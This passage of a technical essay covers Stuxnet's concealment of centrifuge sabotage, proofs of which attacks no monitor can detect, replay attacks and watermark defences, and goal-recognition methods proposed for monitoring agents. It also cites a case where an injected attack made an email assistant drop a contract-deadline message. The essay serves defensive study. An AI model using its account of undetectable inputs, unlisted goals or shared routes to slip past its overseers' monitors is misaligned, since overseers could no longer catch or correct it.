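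It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz had the rotor speeds on a screen. Stuxnet's code suggests that the controllers were linked to a Siemens monitoring product, but Langner could not find that product in any footage of the control rooms. The displays may have been elsewhere, such as on panels in the centrifuge hall.

### Which routine replayed recorded data

Accounts of Stuxnet often merge its rotor-speed and pressure routines. Bulusu's survey, for example, says the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal rotor speeds and replayed them to the operators while it spun the rotors to destruction. Langner's report, which the survey cites, calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The 21-second recording belongs to the pressure routine, where Symantec's two analyses of the code also place it.

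Symantec and Langner disagree about whether the rotor routine replayed anything. According to Symantec's dossier, Stuxnet stored the drives' earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software through a library it had altered on the plant's Windows computers. Langner says that the rotor routine did no recording or playback and that the display was out of date. Either way, an operator would have seen the speeds from before the attack. But if Langner is right, the attackers got a convincing display without forging any data, because the monitoring software depended on the controller for its numbers and the controller had stopped updating them.

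Engineers inspecting a controller they suspected, like operators watching their screens, got their information through something the attackers controlled. Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers read and write their programs from a separate computer. Symantec found that when someone used an infected computer to read back the altered parts of a program, Stuxnet returned a clean copy. It also left its own additions out of any listing of the controller's contents.

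### What people at the plant could notice

Stuxnet could not falsify the sound of the machines. Langner argues that staff in the centrifuge hall should have been able to hear 164 rotors slow from 63,000 rpm to 120 rpm and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets, but he does not cite anyone who heard it. The code could also synchronize the attack across six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, which would have made it even easier to hear.

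The pitch may also have changed less than these figures suggest, because they are the speeds the code ordered. Albright and colleagues note that a spinning rotor takes a long time to slow down. They estimate that in 50 minutes it may have lost less than 200 of its roughly 1,060 revolutions per second, or under a fifth of its speed. The 15-minute run may likewise have ended before the rotors reached their maximum speed.

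Staff could see broken centrifuges. The rotor routine did not interfere with the protection system, so when a rotor cracked, the system isolated the centrifuge and the exhaust valves relieved the pressure, as they did after any other failure. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the damage to look like a reliability problem, so that it would shorten the centrifuges' working lives and make the engineers doubt their ability to run the plant. If a cascade loses one or two centrifuges in an ordinary month, staff could easily attribute two or three more after an attack to bad luck. The extra failures would have been much easier to notice at a plant with a lower failure rate.

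The losses were easier to see across the whole plant. UN inspectors had installed cameras at Natanz that did not depend on the plant's controllers. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that the footage showed workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. In six months between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, Iran dismantled more than 10 percent of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. The highest failure rate that the officials had described as normal, 10 percent a year, would account for about 450 in that time, so the plant was losing centrifuges at roughly twice that rate or more.

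The count revealed a change but not its cause. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts or poor assembly, since most of the trouble was in one of the plant's modules (a block of 18 cascades). They thought it a little odd that the second module Iran built should be worse than the first, and faulty manufacture did not explain why the centrifuges had taken so long to fail, but they could not rule it out. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about Stuxnet, IAEA inspectors noticed the unusual failures in January 2010, and apparently neither they nor the Iranian technicians knew the cause. At that point there was good reason to suspect a manufacturing fault rather than an attack, since plants have such faults all the time and nobody had yet seen an attack like this one.

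### How the attack came to light

The explanation came five months later, when a computer security firm in Belarus investigated computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting, and found malicious files on one of them. Langner names the firm as VirusBlokAda and says it practically stumbled over the malware.

The later version of Stuxnet was conspicuous because of how it spread. It copied itself between Windows computers through several flaws unknown to Microsoft, and it used stolen digital certificates to pose as legitimate driver software. It circulated for at least a year before anyone found it, but antivirus researchers then saw at once that it deserved a closer look. The earlier version, with the pressure routine, spread only through project files for Siemens controllers and looked much like an ordinary project. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November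 2007, but the antivirus industry did not recognize it as Stuxnet until about six years later, when researchers could compare it with the later versions.

Staff at the plant could have found other signs of the attack. If Natanz used the Siemens monitoring product, the infected monitoring computers would have queried the controllers every five seconds for data that no legitimate program had put there. This traffic was obvious in Langner's laboratory, and he believes that an engineer at Natanz who analyzed it would have known within hours that something was wrong. Experienced engineers would also eventually have discovered that Stuxnet was blocking control code for up to an hour at a time, but they first needed a reason to suspect the rotor speeds. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed the published findings.

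Bulusu concludes that only a monitor with physical access to the motors, such as one that picked up their vibrations, could have detected the gap between the reported and real speeds. That conclusion is fair for this particular gap, and it is the main argument for sensors that do not report through the controller. But the odd network traffic was also evidence of an attack, and finding it did not require a sensor on any motor. Langner recognized that traffic in a laboratory, already knowing that the computers were infected, and calls the idea of detecting sophisticated attacks on industrial equipment from network traffic completely unvalidated, so this case does not show that watching the network is generally enough.

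### How much damage Stuxnet did

The link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges is plausible, and some of the evidence for it is strong. After slowing the rotors, the code returned them to 1,064 revolutions per second. In 2008, two years before Stuxnet became public, a government official had given Albright and colleagues exactly that figure as the IR-1's nominal speed. The maximum speed in the code is also very close to the speed at which an IR-1 rotor would fly apart. In November 2010, Iran's president said software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

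The evidence linking Stuxnet to the problems at Natanz has other gaps. Stuxnet attacks only certain makes of motor drive, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the main enrichment plant at Natanz used them. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said Iran had found the virus in time to prevent any harm. Langner (2011) declined to say whether the code had run on the controllers at Natanz, or even whether the equipment seen leaving the plant was broken centrifuges. In a later report, Langner also allowed that the problems recorded in 2009 could have had a different cause.

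Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) uses the IAEA's inventory data to argue that the evidence of Stuxnet's impact is circumstantial and inconclusive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports her argument that the plant's performance improved from year to year, including while Stuxnet was supposed to be damaging it. She grants that performance might have improved faster without Stuxnet. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, believes that Stuxnet caused at most a temporary slowdown in enrichment.

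Albright and colleagues draw a different conclusion from much the same records. Production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while about 1,000 centrifuges went out of service, so anyone monitoring the plant by its output would have concluded that it was doing better than before. They suggest that the operators may have hurried to replace broken machines in the cascades that were still enriching, and that the higher output hid the damage. They also note that the plant was producing far less than its design should have allowed. Choosing between the two accounts would require an estimate of what Natanz would have produced without Stuxnet, which is hard to make for a plant that had never run well.

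## Proved limits of detection, and what test signals and extra sensors add

Stuxnet's recording would probably have gotten past a residual detector, and a more sophisticated one using the same data might also have missed it. Control theorists have proved which changes leave no trace in the measurements and worked out how much an operator gains by adding a sensor or deliberately disturbing the plant.

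### Changes that pass for normal operation

Pasqualetti and colleagues treat any fault or attack as an unknown input $f$ that acts on the plant, on its sensors or on both. Let $y(x, f, t)$ be the measurements at time $t$ when the plant starts in state $x$ and receives that input. The input is *undetectable* if there are two starting states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for which

$$y(x_1, f, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{at all times } t .$$

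The right-hand side describes a plant with nothing wrong with it. If such a plant could have produced exactly the same measurements, no analysis of them can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose a house has two heated rooms, well insulated from each other, and a thermometer in only one. If the radiator in the other room fails, or an intruder turns it up, the thermometer reading won't change. The definition covers both causes. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) classes genuine failures as a special case of attacks.

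How much a monitor can detect also depends on how it uses the measurements. A *static* monitor keeps no memory and only compares readings taken at the same moment. Power-grid operators have used this kind of check for many years. It cannot detect any disturbance of the plant itself, because accurate readings from a disturbed plant still agree with each other, just as two good thermometers agree while a room overheats. It can detect falsified readings only when they contradict one another.

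A *dynamic* monitor also has a model of how the plant moves, so it can check whether each reading follows from the earlier ones. The residual detector with its observer is one example. Attacks are much harder to hide from a dynamic monitor because they have to fit the plant's laws of motion at every instant. Only attacks that excite nothing except the plant's *zero dynamics*, internal motions that never show up at any sensor, escape notice. Some plants have no such motions, given their structure and sensors, so a dynamic monitor can in principle detect every attack on them.

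An *active* monitor adds a test signal to the plant and looks for the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it misses exactly the same attacks as a monitor without a test signal. In a linear plant responses add up, so the measurements are the response to the test signal plus a part due to everything else. If a disturbed plant and a healthy one give the same measurements without the test signal, adding the same response to both keeps the measurements equal. This holds whether or not the adversary knows the signal. Test signals still expose replayed data, so the theorem does not rule out every benefit of using them.

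### Where the sensors are

The placement of sensors can matter more than their number. Pasqualetti and colleagues illustrate this with a small power network of three generators and six buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). Unknown disturbances act at two of the buses, and the monitor measures the angle and speed of the first generator's rotor. In their simulation, the second and third generators become unstable while the first keeps operating normally, so both sensors give accurate readings that show no sign of the disturbances.

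Replacing the speed measurement with a voltage angle at another bus changes the result, although the monitor still has only two sensors. The general rule is that disturbances must have at least as many routes through the network to the sensors as there are unknown inputs, and these routes must have no point in common. In the first arrangement every route ran through the first generator, so the effects of two disturbances could cancel before they reached a sensor, but the second arrangement has two separate routes. If the monitor has the network's state at the time the disturbances start, almost no choice of numerical values for the network then allows an undetectable disturbance. Without that information, some disturbances remain hidden, but for the values in the example these die away by themselves.

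One trustworthy sensor can also be enough to check all the others. Earlier researchers had shown that an attack on as few as four measurements can escape a static monitor on a standard 14-bus test grid. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if one voltage angle or rotor angle is measured exactly, a dynamic monitor can detect falsified data however many of the other readings are false. The monitor can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from that one sensor's readings over time, so it can calculate what every other sensor should report. The result holds only if the model is accurate, the attacker changes only the data, and the one sensor is protected from tampering. A second display fed by the same compromised controller would not count as a protected sensor.

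### Limits when there is noise

Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker can hide small changes in the noise, and the measurements can at best show that an attack is likely. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) consider an attacker who replaces the commands sent to the plant but does not tamper with the sensors. They call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector can do better than guessing. This happens exactly when the KL divergence between the distributions of the altered and normal measurements is zero.

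For other attacks, the divergence limits how quickly evidence can build up. If it grows by $\epsilon$ nats per step and the operator keeps the detection rate above some fixed level, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability falls no faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ after $k$ steps, for large $k$. At 0.005 nats per step, reaching a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,800 steps. Lorden's law gives about the same delay for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, but the limit here applies to every possible detector.

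Bai and colleagues also bound the harm that such an attacker can do. They measure harm by the average squared error of the observer's predictions, in units of the normal residual's variance. With $m$ measurements, an attack that supplies at most $\epsilon$ nats per step can add no more than

$$m\left[\bar\delta\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{m}\right) - 1\right], \qquad \text{where } \bar\delta(x) = 2x + 1 + \log \bar\delta(x) .$$

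With one sensor and a divergence of 0.005 nats per step, the bound on the error is about 0.15. Cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the possible error, so attacks that take four times as long to detect can still do half as much harm per step. At zero divergence the bound is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm.

This last result holds only for plants without the hidden motions described above, and only if the sensor readings haven't been falsified. "Harm" here also means harm to the observer's estimate, so turning the thermostat up to 25 degrees counts as harmless.

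A divergence that grows at a steady rate eventually reveals an attack, however low the rate. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) therefore uses a stricter standard for stealth, in which the total divergence stays below a fixed limit for as long as the attack lasts. If that total is at most 0.01 nats, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.1. According to the paper, many nonlinear systems admit attacks that meet this standard, so observing for longer does not always help.

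Marelli and colleagues call an attack asymptotically detectable if it permanently changes the statistics of the measurements. A monitor's confidence can then approach certainty as data accumulate. By this definition, every attack that ends is undetectable, because its effect on the long-run average vanishes. But a practical monitor uses a sliding window, and can detect a temporary attack with a confidence that depends on the lengths of the attack and the window.

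### Replay against a residual detector

An attacker can get around the requirement for honest sensors by replaying recorded readings, as Stuxnet's pressure routine did. The abstract of a talk on the original research, given at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders playing back a recorded security video. The attacker doesn't need to know how the plant works.

Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, explain when a chi-square detector fails against it. During the replay, the observer keeps running, but on old readings. Let $d_k$ be the gap between its current estimate and the estimate it held at the matching moment of the recording. If the controller sets its commands by the rule $u_k = F\hat{x}_k$, the observer equation given earlier leads to

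$$d_{k+1} = (A + BF - LC)\,d_k, \qquad r_k = r'_k - C d_k ,$$

where $r'_k$ is the residual from the time of the recording. (Yaghooti and colleagues use a slightly different observer, which changes the matrix but not the reasoning.) If repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks the gap, the gap soon disappears and the detector is left with the recorded residuals. These are perfectly normal. The alarm rate falls to the false-alarm rate, and the detector is useless. If the matrix instead makes the gap grow, the residual grows with it and a long replay sets off the alarm.

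The room with the thermostat falls into the first group. Suppose the thermostat adds 2 kilowatts of heating for every degree below its target, and the observer corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual each minute, as before. Each minute, the gap then shrinks to $0.99 - 0.10 - 0.20 = 0.69$ of its previous size. After ten minutes, a gap of one degree falls to about 0.02 degrees, far below the thermometer's noise of 0.1, whatever the real room's temperature is by then.

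The recording has the same distribution as live data, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Bai and colleagues' guarantee that a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm does not apply, because the sensors' true readings never arrive. The problem also extends beyond simple linear plants. *DynaMark* (2025) contains a similar derivation for the controllers of industrial machine tools, where the residuals under replay are also indistinguishable from normal ones.

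### Adding a secret signal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy that engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller calculates its usual command $u^*_k$, draws a random number $\Delta u_k$, and sends

$$u_k = u^*_k + \Delta u_k .$$

The observer receives the whole command, including the random part, so it knows what response to expect. Live readings contain this response. A recording contains the response to random numbers from the past, which no longer match. The residual therefore grows for two reasons: the expected response is missing, and an old one is there in its place. If the random numbers have covariance $Q$, the average of the chi-square statistic $z_k$ rises from $m$ to

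$$m + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C^\top \Sigma^{-1} C\, V\right), \qquad V = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} M^i B Q B^\top (M^i)^\top ,$$

where $M$ is the matrix that governs the gap, $\Sigma$ is the residual's normal covariance, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor of 2 comes from the two mismatches.

Suppose the watermark varies the room's heating by about half a kilowatt, which changes the temperature by about 0.025 degrees in a minute. Under replay, the average of $z_k$ rises from 1 to about 1.2. A single reading is not enough to establish a replay, so the detector has to combine evidence over many minutes. A watermark of 1 kilowatt would raise the average to about 1.9.

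Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the idea from replay to sensors that may lie in any way they like. Their simplest case is a plant with one honest actuator and one suspect sensor,

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b\,(g_k + e_k) + w_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the usual command, $e_k$ the secret signal and $w_k$ random noise. Without $e_k$, a dishonest sensor that knew the control rule could report a simulation of the plant, and the actuator would have no means of telling simulated noise from real noise. With the secret signal, the actuator can run two tests on the reported values $z_k$ (here readings, not the chi-square statistic). It first subtracts everything it can predict, including the effect of the secret signal, and checks that the remainder has the variance of the noise:

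$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} (z_{k+1} - a z_k - b g_k - b e_k)^2 \to \sigma_w^2 .$$

It then repeats the calculation without subtracting the secret signal, and checks for the larger variance $b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_w^2$.

A sensor can pass both tests only if $v_k$, the distortion it adds to the noise, is uncorrelated with the secret signal. But the sensor observes only the sum of the noise and the secret signal's effect, and cannot separate them, so it cannot offset one without also disturbing the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both tests forever, $v_k$ must have zero average power. If the plant is stable, the average squared difference between reported and true readings is also zero.

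This strong guarantee depends on a linear plant with known parameters and an unlimited number of observations. In practice, the operator has to choose a finite window and accept some false alarms. The method also needs an actuator that the attacker doesn't control, and the signal it adds must stay secret. Stuxnet had taken over the controllers that issued the commands, so it could have accessed a signal generated inside them.

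### What the signal costs

A watermark makes control worse, since it pushes the plant away from the commands that the controller considers best. The usual measure is the LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) cost $J$, a weighted average of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. Yaghooti and colleagues give the cost with a watermark as

$$J' = J + \mathrm{tr}\!\left[(U + B^\top S B)\,Q\right].$$

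The matrix $U$ sets the weight of control effort in the cost function, and $S$ gives the future cost of a disturbance to the state. Both the extra cost and the rise in the detector's average are proportional to $Q$. In the room, a 0.5-kilowatt watermark adds about 0.05 degrees to the temperature's variation, and a 1-kilowatt watermark adds about 0.11. Nobody would notice either change, but a machine tool or an aircraft may have a much smaller tolerance for deviations.

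Designers therefore usually fix the loss they can tolerate and look for the most detectable signal within that limit. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) states the problem this way, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a version for nonlinear plants that keeps the existing controller, observer and detector unchanged. Liu, Mo and colleagues found in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) that the best watermark usually acts through a single combination of actuators, the one with the most detectable effect for a given loss. Their algorithm learns the plant's parameters as it runs, so the operator does not need an exact model beforehand.

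Liu and colleagues also express the benefit as a KL divergence, which the watermark raises above zero. With a single sensor, let $\rho$ be the variance of the watermark's effect on the readings divided by the variance of everything else in them. The expected divergence between replayed and live readings is then

$$\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \rho) .$$

A watermark with a tenth of the variance of the rest provides about 0.05 nats per reading. If successive readings were independent, Lorden's law would give a delay of about 180 steps at one false alarm per 10,000 steps. Without the watermark, the delay would have no limit.

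Detection also depends on how often the controller samples the plant. Faster sampling improves control, but it makes each reading noisier and the watermark harder to detect. In a simulated quadrotor, Yaghooti and colleagues got the best detection by sampling every 0.1 seconds, but the control cost was 38 percent higher than with sampling every 0.01 seconds. Some designs avoid the loss of control performance. In one described by Liu and colleagues, each sensor's output passes through a watermark generator, and the receiver removes the watermark before using the data.

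### Telling a fault from an attack

A chi-square detector with a watermark raises an alarm for both replayed readings and a broken sensor. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli (2017), in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*, separate the two by adding a second detector, which simulates the plant's response to the watermark alone and multiplies the result by the readings it receives. The product is positive on average if the readings are live, and zero on average if they are independent of the watermark, as a recording is. A persistently low value triggers an alarm.

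Weerakkody and colleagues tested the two detectors on a simulated fault, a constant error that appeared in some of the sensors at step 210, and averaged the results over 500 trials. The chi-square detector raised an alarm because the readings no longer fitted the model, but the correlation detector did not, because the faulty sensors' readings still contained the watermark. They suggest treating an alarm from both detectors as a likely attack and an alarm from the chi-square detector alone as a likely fault.

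The rule is sensible for drifting sensors, which Weerakkody and colleagues simulated, but it would probably misjudge some other faults. If a heater stopped working altogether, it would no longer carry the watermark into the room, and both detectors could raise an alarm with no attacker involved. Weerakkody and colleagues claim only that the method can often tell faults from attacks. The watermarks in their main comparisons also raised the control cost by between 15 and 105 percent.

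For the thermostat, the two detectors would respond roughly as follows. The last row is inferred from how the detectors work and is not one of the published tests.

| Event | Chi-square detector | Correlation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Silent | Silent |
| Constant error in a sensor | Alarm | Silent |
| Replay of recorded readings | Alarm | Alarm |
| Set-point moved from 20 to 25 degrees | Silent | Silent |

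### Which adversaries a test signal exposes

These successes are consistent with the theorem that a test signal adds nothing, because the two results assume different adversaries. The adversary in the theorem knows the plant's model and its complete state at every moment, and adds a disturbance to the live signals. The response to the test signal stays in the data, so the adversary passes the test without learning the signal. An attacker who replays a recording replaces the live signals with it, which removes the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues likewise conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack, since an active monitor can detect it.

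So a watermark helps against an adversary who has to invent or recycle data without access to the live signals. The random numbers must stay secret, and the live measurements need protection too, which Weerakkody and colleagues point out encryption can provide. If an attacker on the network can read neither the commands nor the measurements, any false data they send are independent of the watermark, and their expected correlation with it is zero.

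Whether this is a realistic limit on attackers depends on the plant. It is plausible for someone who has broken into a network link, but much less so for an insider or for malware inside the controller. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), researchers tested dynamic watermarking first on a laboratory transport testbed and then on a real self-driving vehicle. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the method to controllers that steer by camera. Replayed images do not show the response to the latest commands, and if this mismatch persists, a supervisor program switches to a stopping routine that does not use the images.

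### Live data about the wrong goal

A watermark or a protected sensor shows whether the data come from the plant as it is now. Turning the thermostat up to 25 degrees doesn't change the result of that check, because the heater still carries out its commands, including the watermark. A second thermometer that no intruder could reach would confirm that the room is at 25 degrees.

The second thermometer is still useful because it gives the owner a true temperature to compare with the intended one. Without it, an intruder could change the target and hide the change by replaying a recording of the old temperature. But the comparison also requires the intended temperature, which neither instrument measures. Pasqualetti and colleagues' definition applies to the goal much as it does to the plant, since a room that an intruder has set to 25 degrees gives the same measurements as one whose owner wants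 it at 25 degrees.

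## Inferring an agent's goal from its actions

A thermostat's target is easy to infer because the room's temperature settles there. The goal of an agent that takes many kinds of action is harder to infer, and its principal would like to know the goal before the agent achieves it. Researchers have two main ways of inferring goals from actions. In *goal recognition*, an observer starts with a list of possible goals and works out which one best explains what the agent has done. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer estimates how much the agent values each situation and action, without starting from a list of goals.

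### Comparing the costs of plans

Early goal-recognition programs relied on a library of known plans for each goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a given goal. The method rejects a goal unless the observed actions fit at least one of its most efficient plans, so a single wasted step can eliminate the agent's true goal. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, ranked the goals by probability instead.

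The observer gives each goal $G$ on the list a prior probability $P(G)$, and the planner finds two costs for it. The first, $c(G,O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes the observed actions $O$. The second, $c(G,\bar O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't include them all. The probability of the goal is then

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\, P(O \mid G)\, P(G), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O).$$

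Here $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the likelihood falls as the observed actions become a less efficient way to reach the goal.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes an airport hall that can serve as an example. A traveler enters at the bottom and walks one square at a time, up, down or sideways. Gate A is four squares up and two to the left, and gate B is four up and two to the right, so each is six steps away. After walking four steps straight up, the traveler can still reach either gate in six steps total. Each gate can also be reached by other six-step routes, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both, and with equal priors each gate has a probability of 50 percent.

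Then the traveler turns left. The total for A is still six steps, but reaching B from here would bring the total to eight, so $\Delta$ for B is 2. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is 0.5 for A and 0.12 for B, which gives A a probability of 81 percent. One more step left brings the traveler to gate A and raises that probability to 97 percent.

The prior can outweigh this evidence. Suppose A is the assigned gate and an intruder diverts 1 traveler in 1,000 to B. A diverted traveler who walks four steps up and two to the right reaches gate B, but the formula gives B a probability of only 2.7 percent, because a traveler bound for A who makes a detour is still the more likely explanation. With $\beta = 2$, which makes detours much less likely, the probability of B rises to 60 percent. So the observer needs a reasonable estimate of how often hijackings happen and how directly the agent usually works.

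Ramírez and Geffner tested the method with equal priors on six sets of problems. In one set, a hacker pursues one of about 15 goals, made up of attacks on several servers. With only a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely, and on average 1.8 goals shared the top rank. With half the actions visible, the true goal was always the only one ranked first. These are good results, but the simulated hackers followed optimal plans, and their goals were always among the candidates the method considered.

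The method also needs accurate plan costs. In one puzzle, the task was to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. With a tenth of the actions visible, the method always ranked the right word among the most likely when it used a planner that found the lowest-cost plans, but never did when it used a faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found.

### When the goal changes on the way

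A monitor has to update its estimate while the agent works. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) defines this task, *online* goal recognition, as a series of recognition problems, one for each moment, using all the actions up to then. Solving every problem from scratch is slow, because the method above needs 1,000 planner runs for 10 possible goals and 50 actions.

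*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) reduces this to at most 510, and to 10 in the best case. The paper's program plans an ideal route to each goal at the start. As the agent moves, it joins the path taken so far to a route from the agent's current position to each goal. It scores each goal by dividing the cost of the ideal route by the cost of the joined one. A score of 1 means the agent's path so far fits an ideal route to that goal.

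Goal recognition usually treats the goal as fixed. For example, *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín et al., 2022) assumes that the opponent's goal and plan do not change during the episode. Suppose instead that a traveler in the airport hall heads for gate A, takes two steps left and three up, and then switches to gate B when gate A is one step away. The table applies Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with equal priors and $\beta = 1$, to the whole path.

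| Steps taken | Extra steps if the goal is A | Extra steps if the goal is B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the goal changes here) | 0 | 4 | 3% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

B becomes the favorite only on the third step after the change, because the first five steps still count against it. An observer who had started watching at the change would have given B a probability of 81 percent after one step, but a monitor doesn't know in advance when the change will happen. A CUSUM limits the problem by never letting its sum fall below zero, so a long period of normal behavior cannot build up a large amount of evidence against a change.

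Some shortcuts that speed up online goal recognition make a late change of goal harder to detect. Vered and Kaminka's program can permanently drop a goal once the agent moves away from it, for instance at an angle of more than 120 degrees. They call this a risky decision because the program can then return the wrong answer even after observing every action. This can happen when an agent with one fixed goal takes an indirect route. It can also happen when an intruder redirects the agent halfway, since the new goal may be one the program has already dropped.

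### How long a goal can stay ambiguous

During the four shared steps up the hall, no method that relies on route costs can do better than the prior. Keren and colleagues call the longest such stretch the *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of an environment. They define it as

$$\text{wcd} = \max_{\pi}\, |\pi| ,$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in $\pi$, and $\pi$ ranges over all sequences of actions that begin a cheapest plan for at least two different goals. In the hall the wcd is 4. A smaller value is better for the observer, because an agent on a cheapest route must reveal its goal sooner.

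A planner calculates it by directing two travelers, one to each gate, with a small discount on every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the travelers stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow. In the hall, any discount below a sixth of a step works.

The hall's designer can reduce the wcd from 4 to 0 by placing a single barrier just above the entrance, which forces every traveler to start by stepping left or right and makes neither route longer. A fix like this isn't always available. Keren and colleagues looked for actions to remove in four sets of benchmark problems, on the condition that the best plan for reaching each goal got no worse. Within half an hour per problem, their faster algorithm found an improvement in 47 percent of the problems in one set but only 9 to 21 percent in the others.

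The barrier's effect also depends on travelers taking the shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, show that if travelers may waste up to two steps, the wcd rises to 6 and the single barrier makes no difference. Three barriers bring the wcd back to 0. Gaps in sensor coverage also prolong the ambiguity. In one version of the hall with the barrier, a traveler can take one step unseen, and an extra sensor next to the entrance fixes this. The 2019 paper concentrates on agents that take no account of the observer, an assumption that may not hold for an intruder.

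A wcd of 0 doesn't cover a goal that changes after the start. Suppose a traveler bound for A steps left around the barrier and then switches to B. From that square, the shortest routes to both gates again share up to four steps, straight up the hall. An observer who had settled on A after the first step would stay wrongly confident throughout those steps. To bound the delay in detecting a hijacking, a designer would have to examine every square where the change might happen, not only the entrance.

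The time an agent takes to act can be evidence of its goal when its actions are uninformative. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024), people guessed which of two targets a player was aiming for in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They relied mostly on the player's moves, but when these were uninformative, the length of a pause also influenced their guesses. This was a sensible clue, since participants in an earlier phase of the experiment had spent an average of 2.8 seconds on an easy goal and 7.8 on a harder one. Using it depends on knowing roughly how long a person takes to think, and a monitor would need similar knowledge about its agent.

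### Missing goals and double goals

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines the recognition problem so that the agent's true goal is always on the list of candidate goals. Pozanco and colleagues make the same assumption. It is reasonable in an airport with two gates, but an intruder may choose a goal that nobody listed.

Suppose a traveler walks straight to a staff door two squares left of the entrance and two up, and stops there. If the list contains only the two gates, the formula gives gate A a probability of 97 percent, because the door is on one of the shortest routes to that gate. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so a traveler with an unlisted goal always appears to have a listed one.

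Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method can at least reject every goal on the list, which would suggest that one is missing. It could not do so for the staff door, because the path fits gate A perfectly. It also rejects every goal when an agent is merely inefficient. In an example from their 2010 paper, a walker wanders to one of six listed goals along a path that fits no optimal plan for any of them. An empty result could therefore mean either an inefficient agent or a missing goal.

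A complete list of an AI agent's possible goals is hard to imagine. In the public hijacking competition, for example, one attack led an email assistant to omit a message about a contract deadline from its summary. A monitor's designer could list broad categories such as theft or sabotage, but a planner cannot compute the cost of reaching a goal without a precise description of it.

Agents that pursue two goals at once pose another problem. Ramírez and Geffner handle them by listing each combination as a separate goal, and their hacker problems include combinations of up to three attacks. The list grows quickly, since 10 goals can form 1,023 combinations. Even with every combination listed, a traveler told to visit gate A and then gate B looks the same as one going only to gate A until the first traveler leaves gate A. If the second goal is instead the staff door on the way to gate A, visiting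 both requires no detour and the two travelers may never behave differently, which makes this case the counterpart of an undetectable attack on a plant.

Some methods score each goal separately, so that two goals need not compete. Pereira and colleagues use *landmarks*, conditions that every plan for a goal must satisfy at some point, such as opening the log before diagnosing the failed job. The version tested by Wilken and colleagues scores a goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has reached:

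$$h(G) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ reached so far}}{\text{all landmarks of } G} .$$

An agent that completes two goals ends with a full score for both. But landmarks that the two goals share raise both scores even if the agent pursues only one, so another version gives shared landmarks less weight.

Wilken and colleagues also found that the original scores partly depended on the problem's description, because conditions that were already true at the start counted as landmarks reached. Before the agent had done anything, a goal with two of its four landmarks already true would score 50 percent, and a goal with two of ten would score 20 percent. A monitor using these scores could therefore favor a goal without any evidence from the agent's behavior. They report that ignoring the initial conditions improved recognition.

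### From goals to rewards

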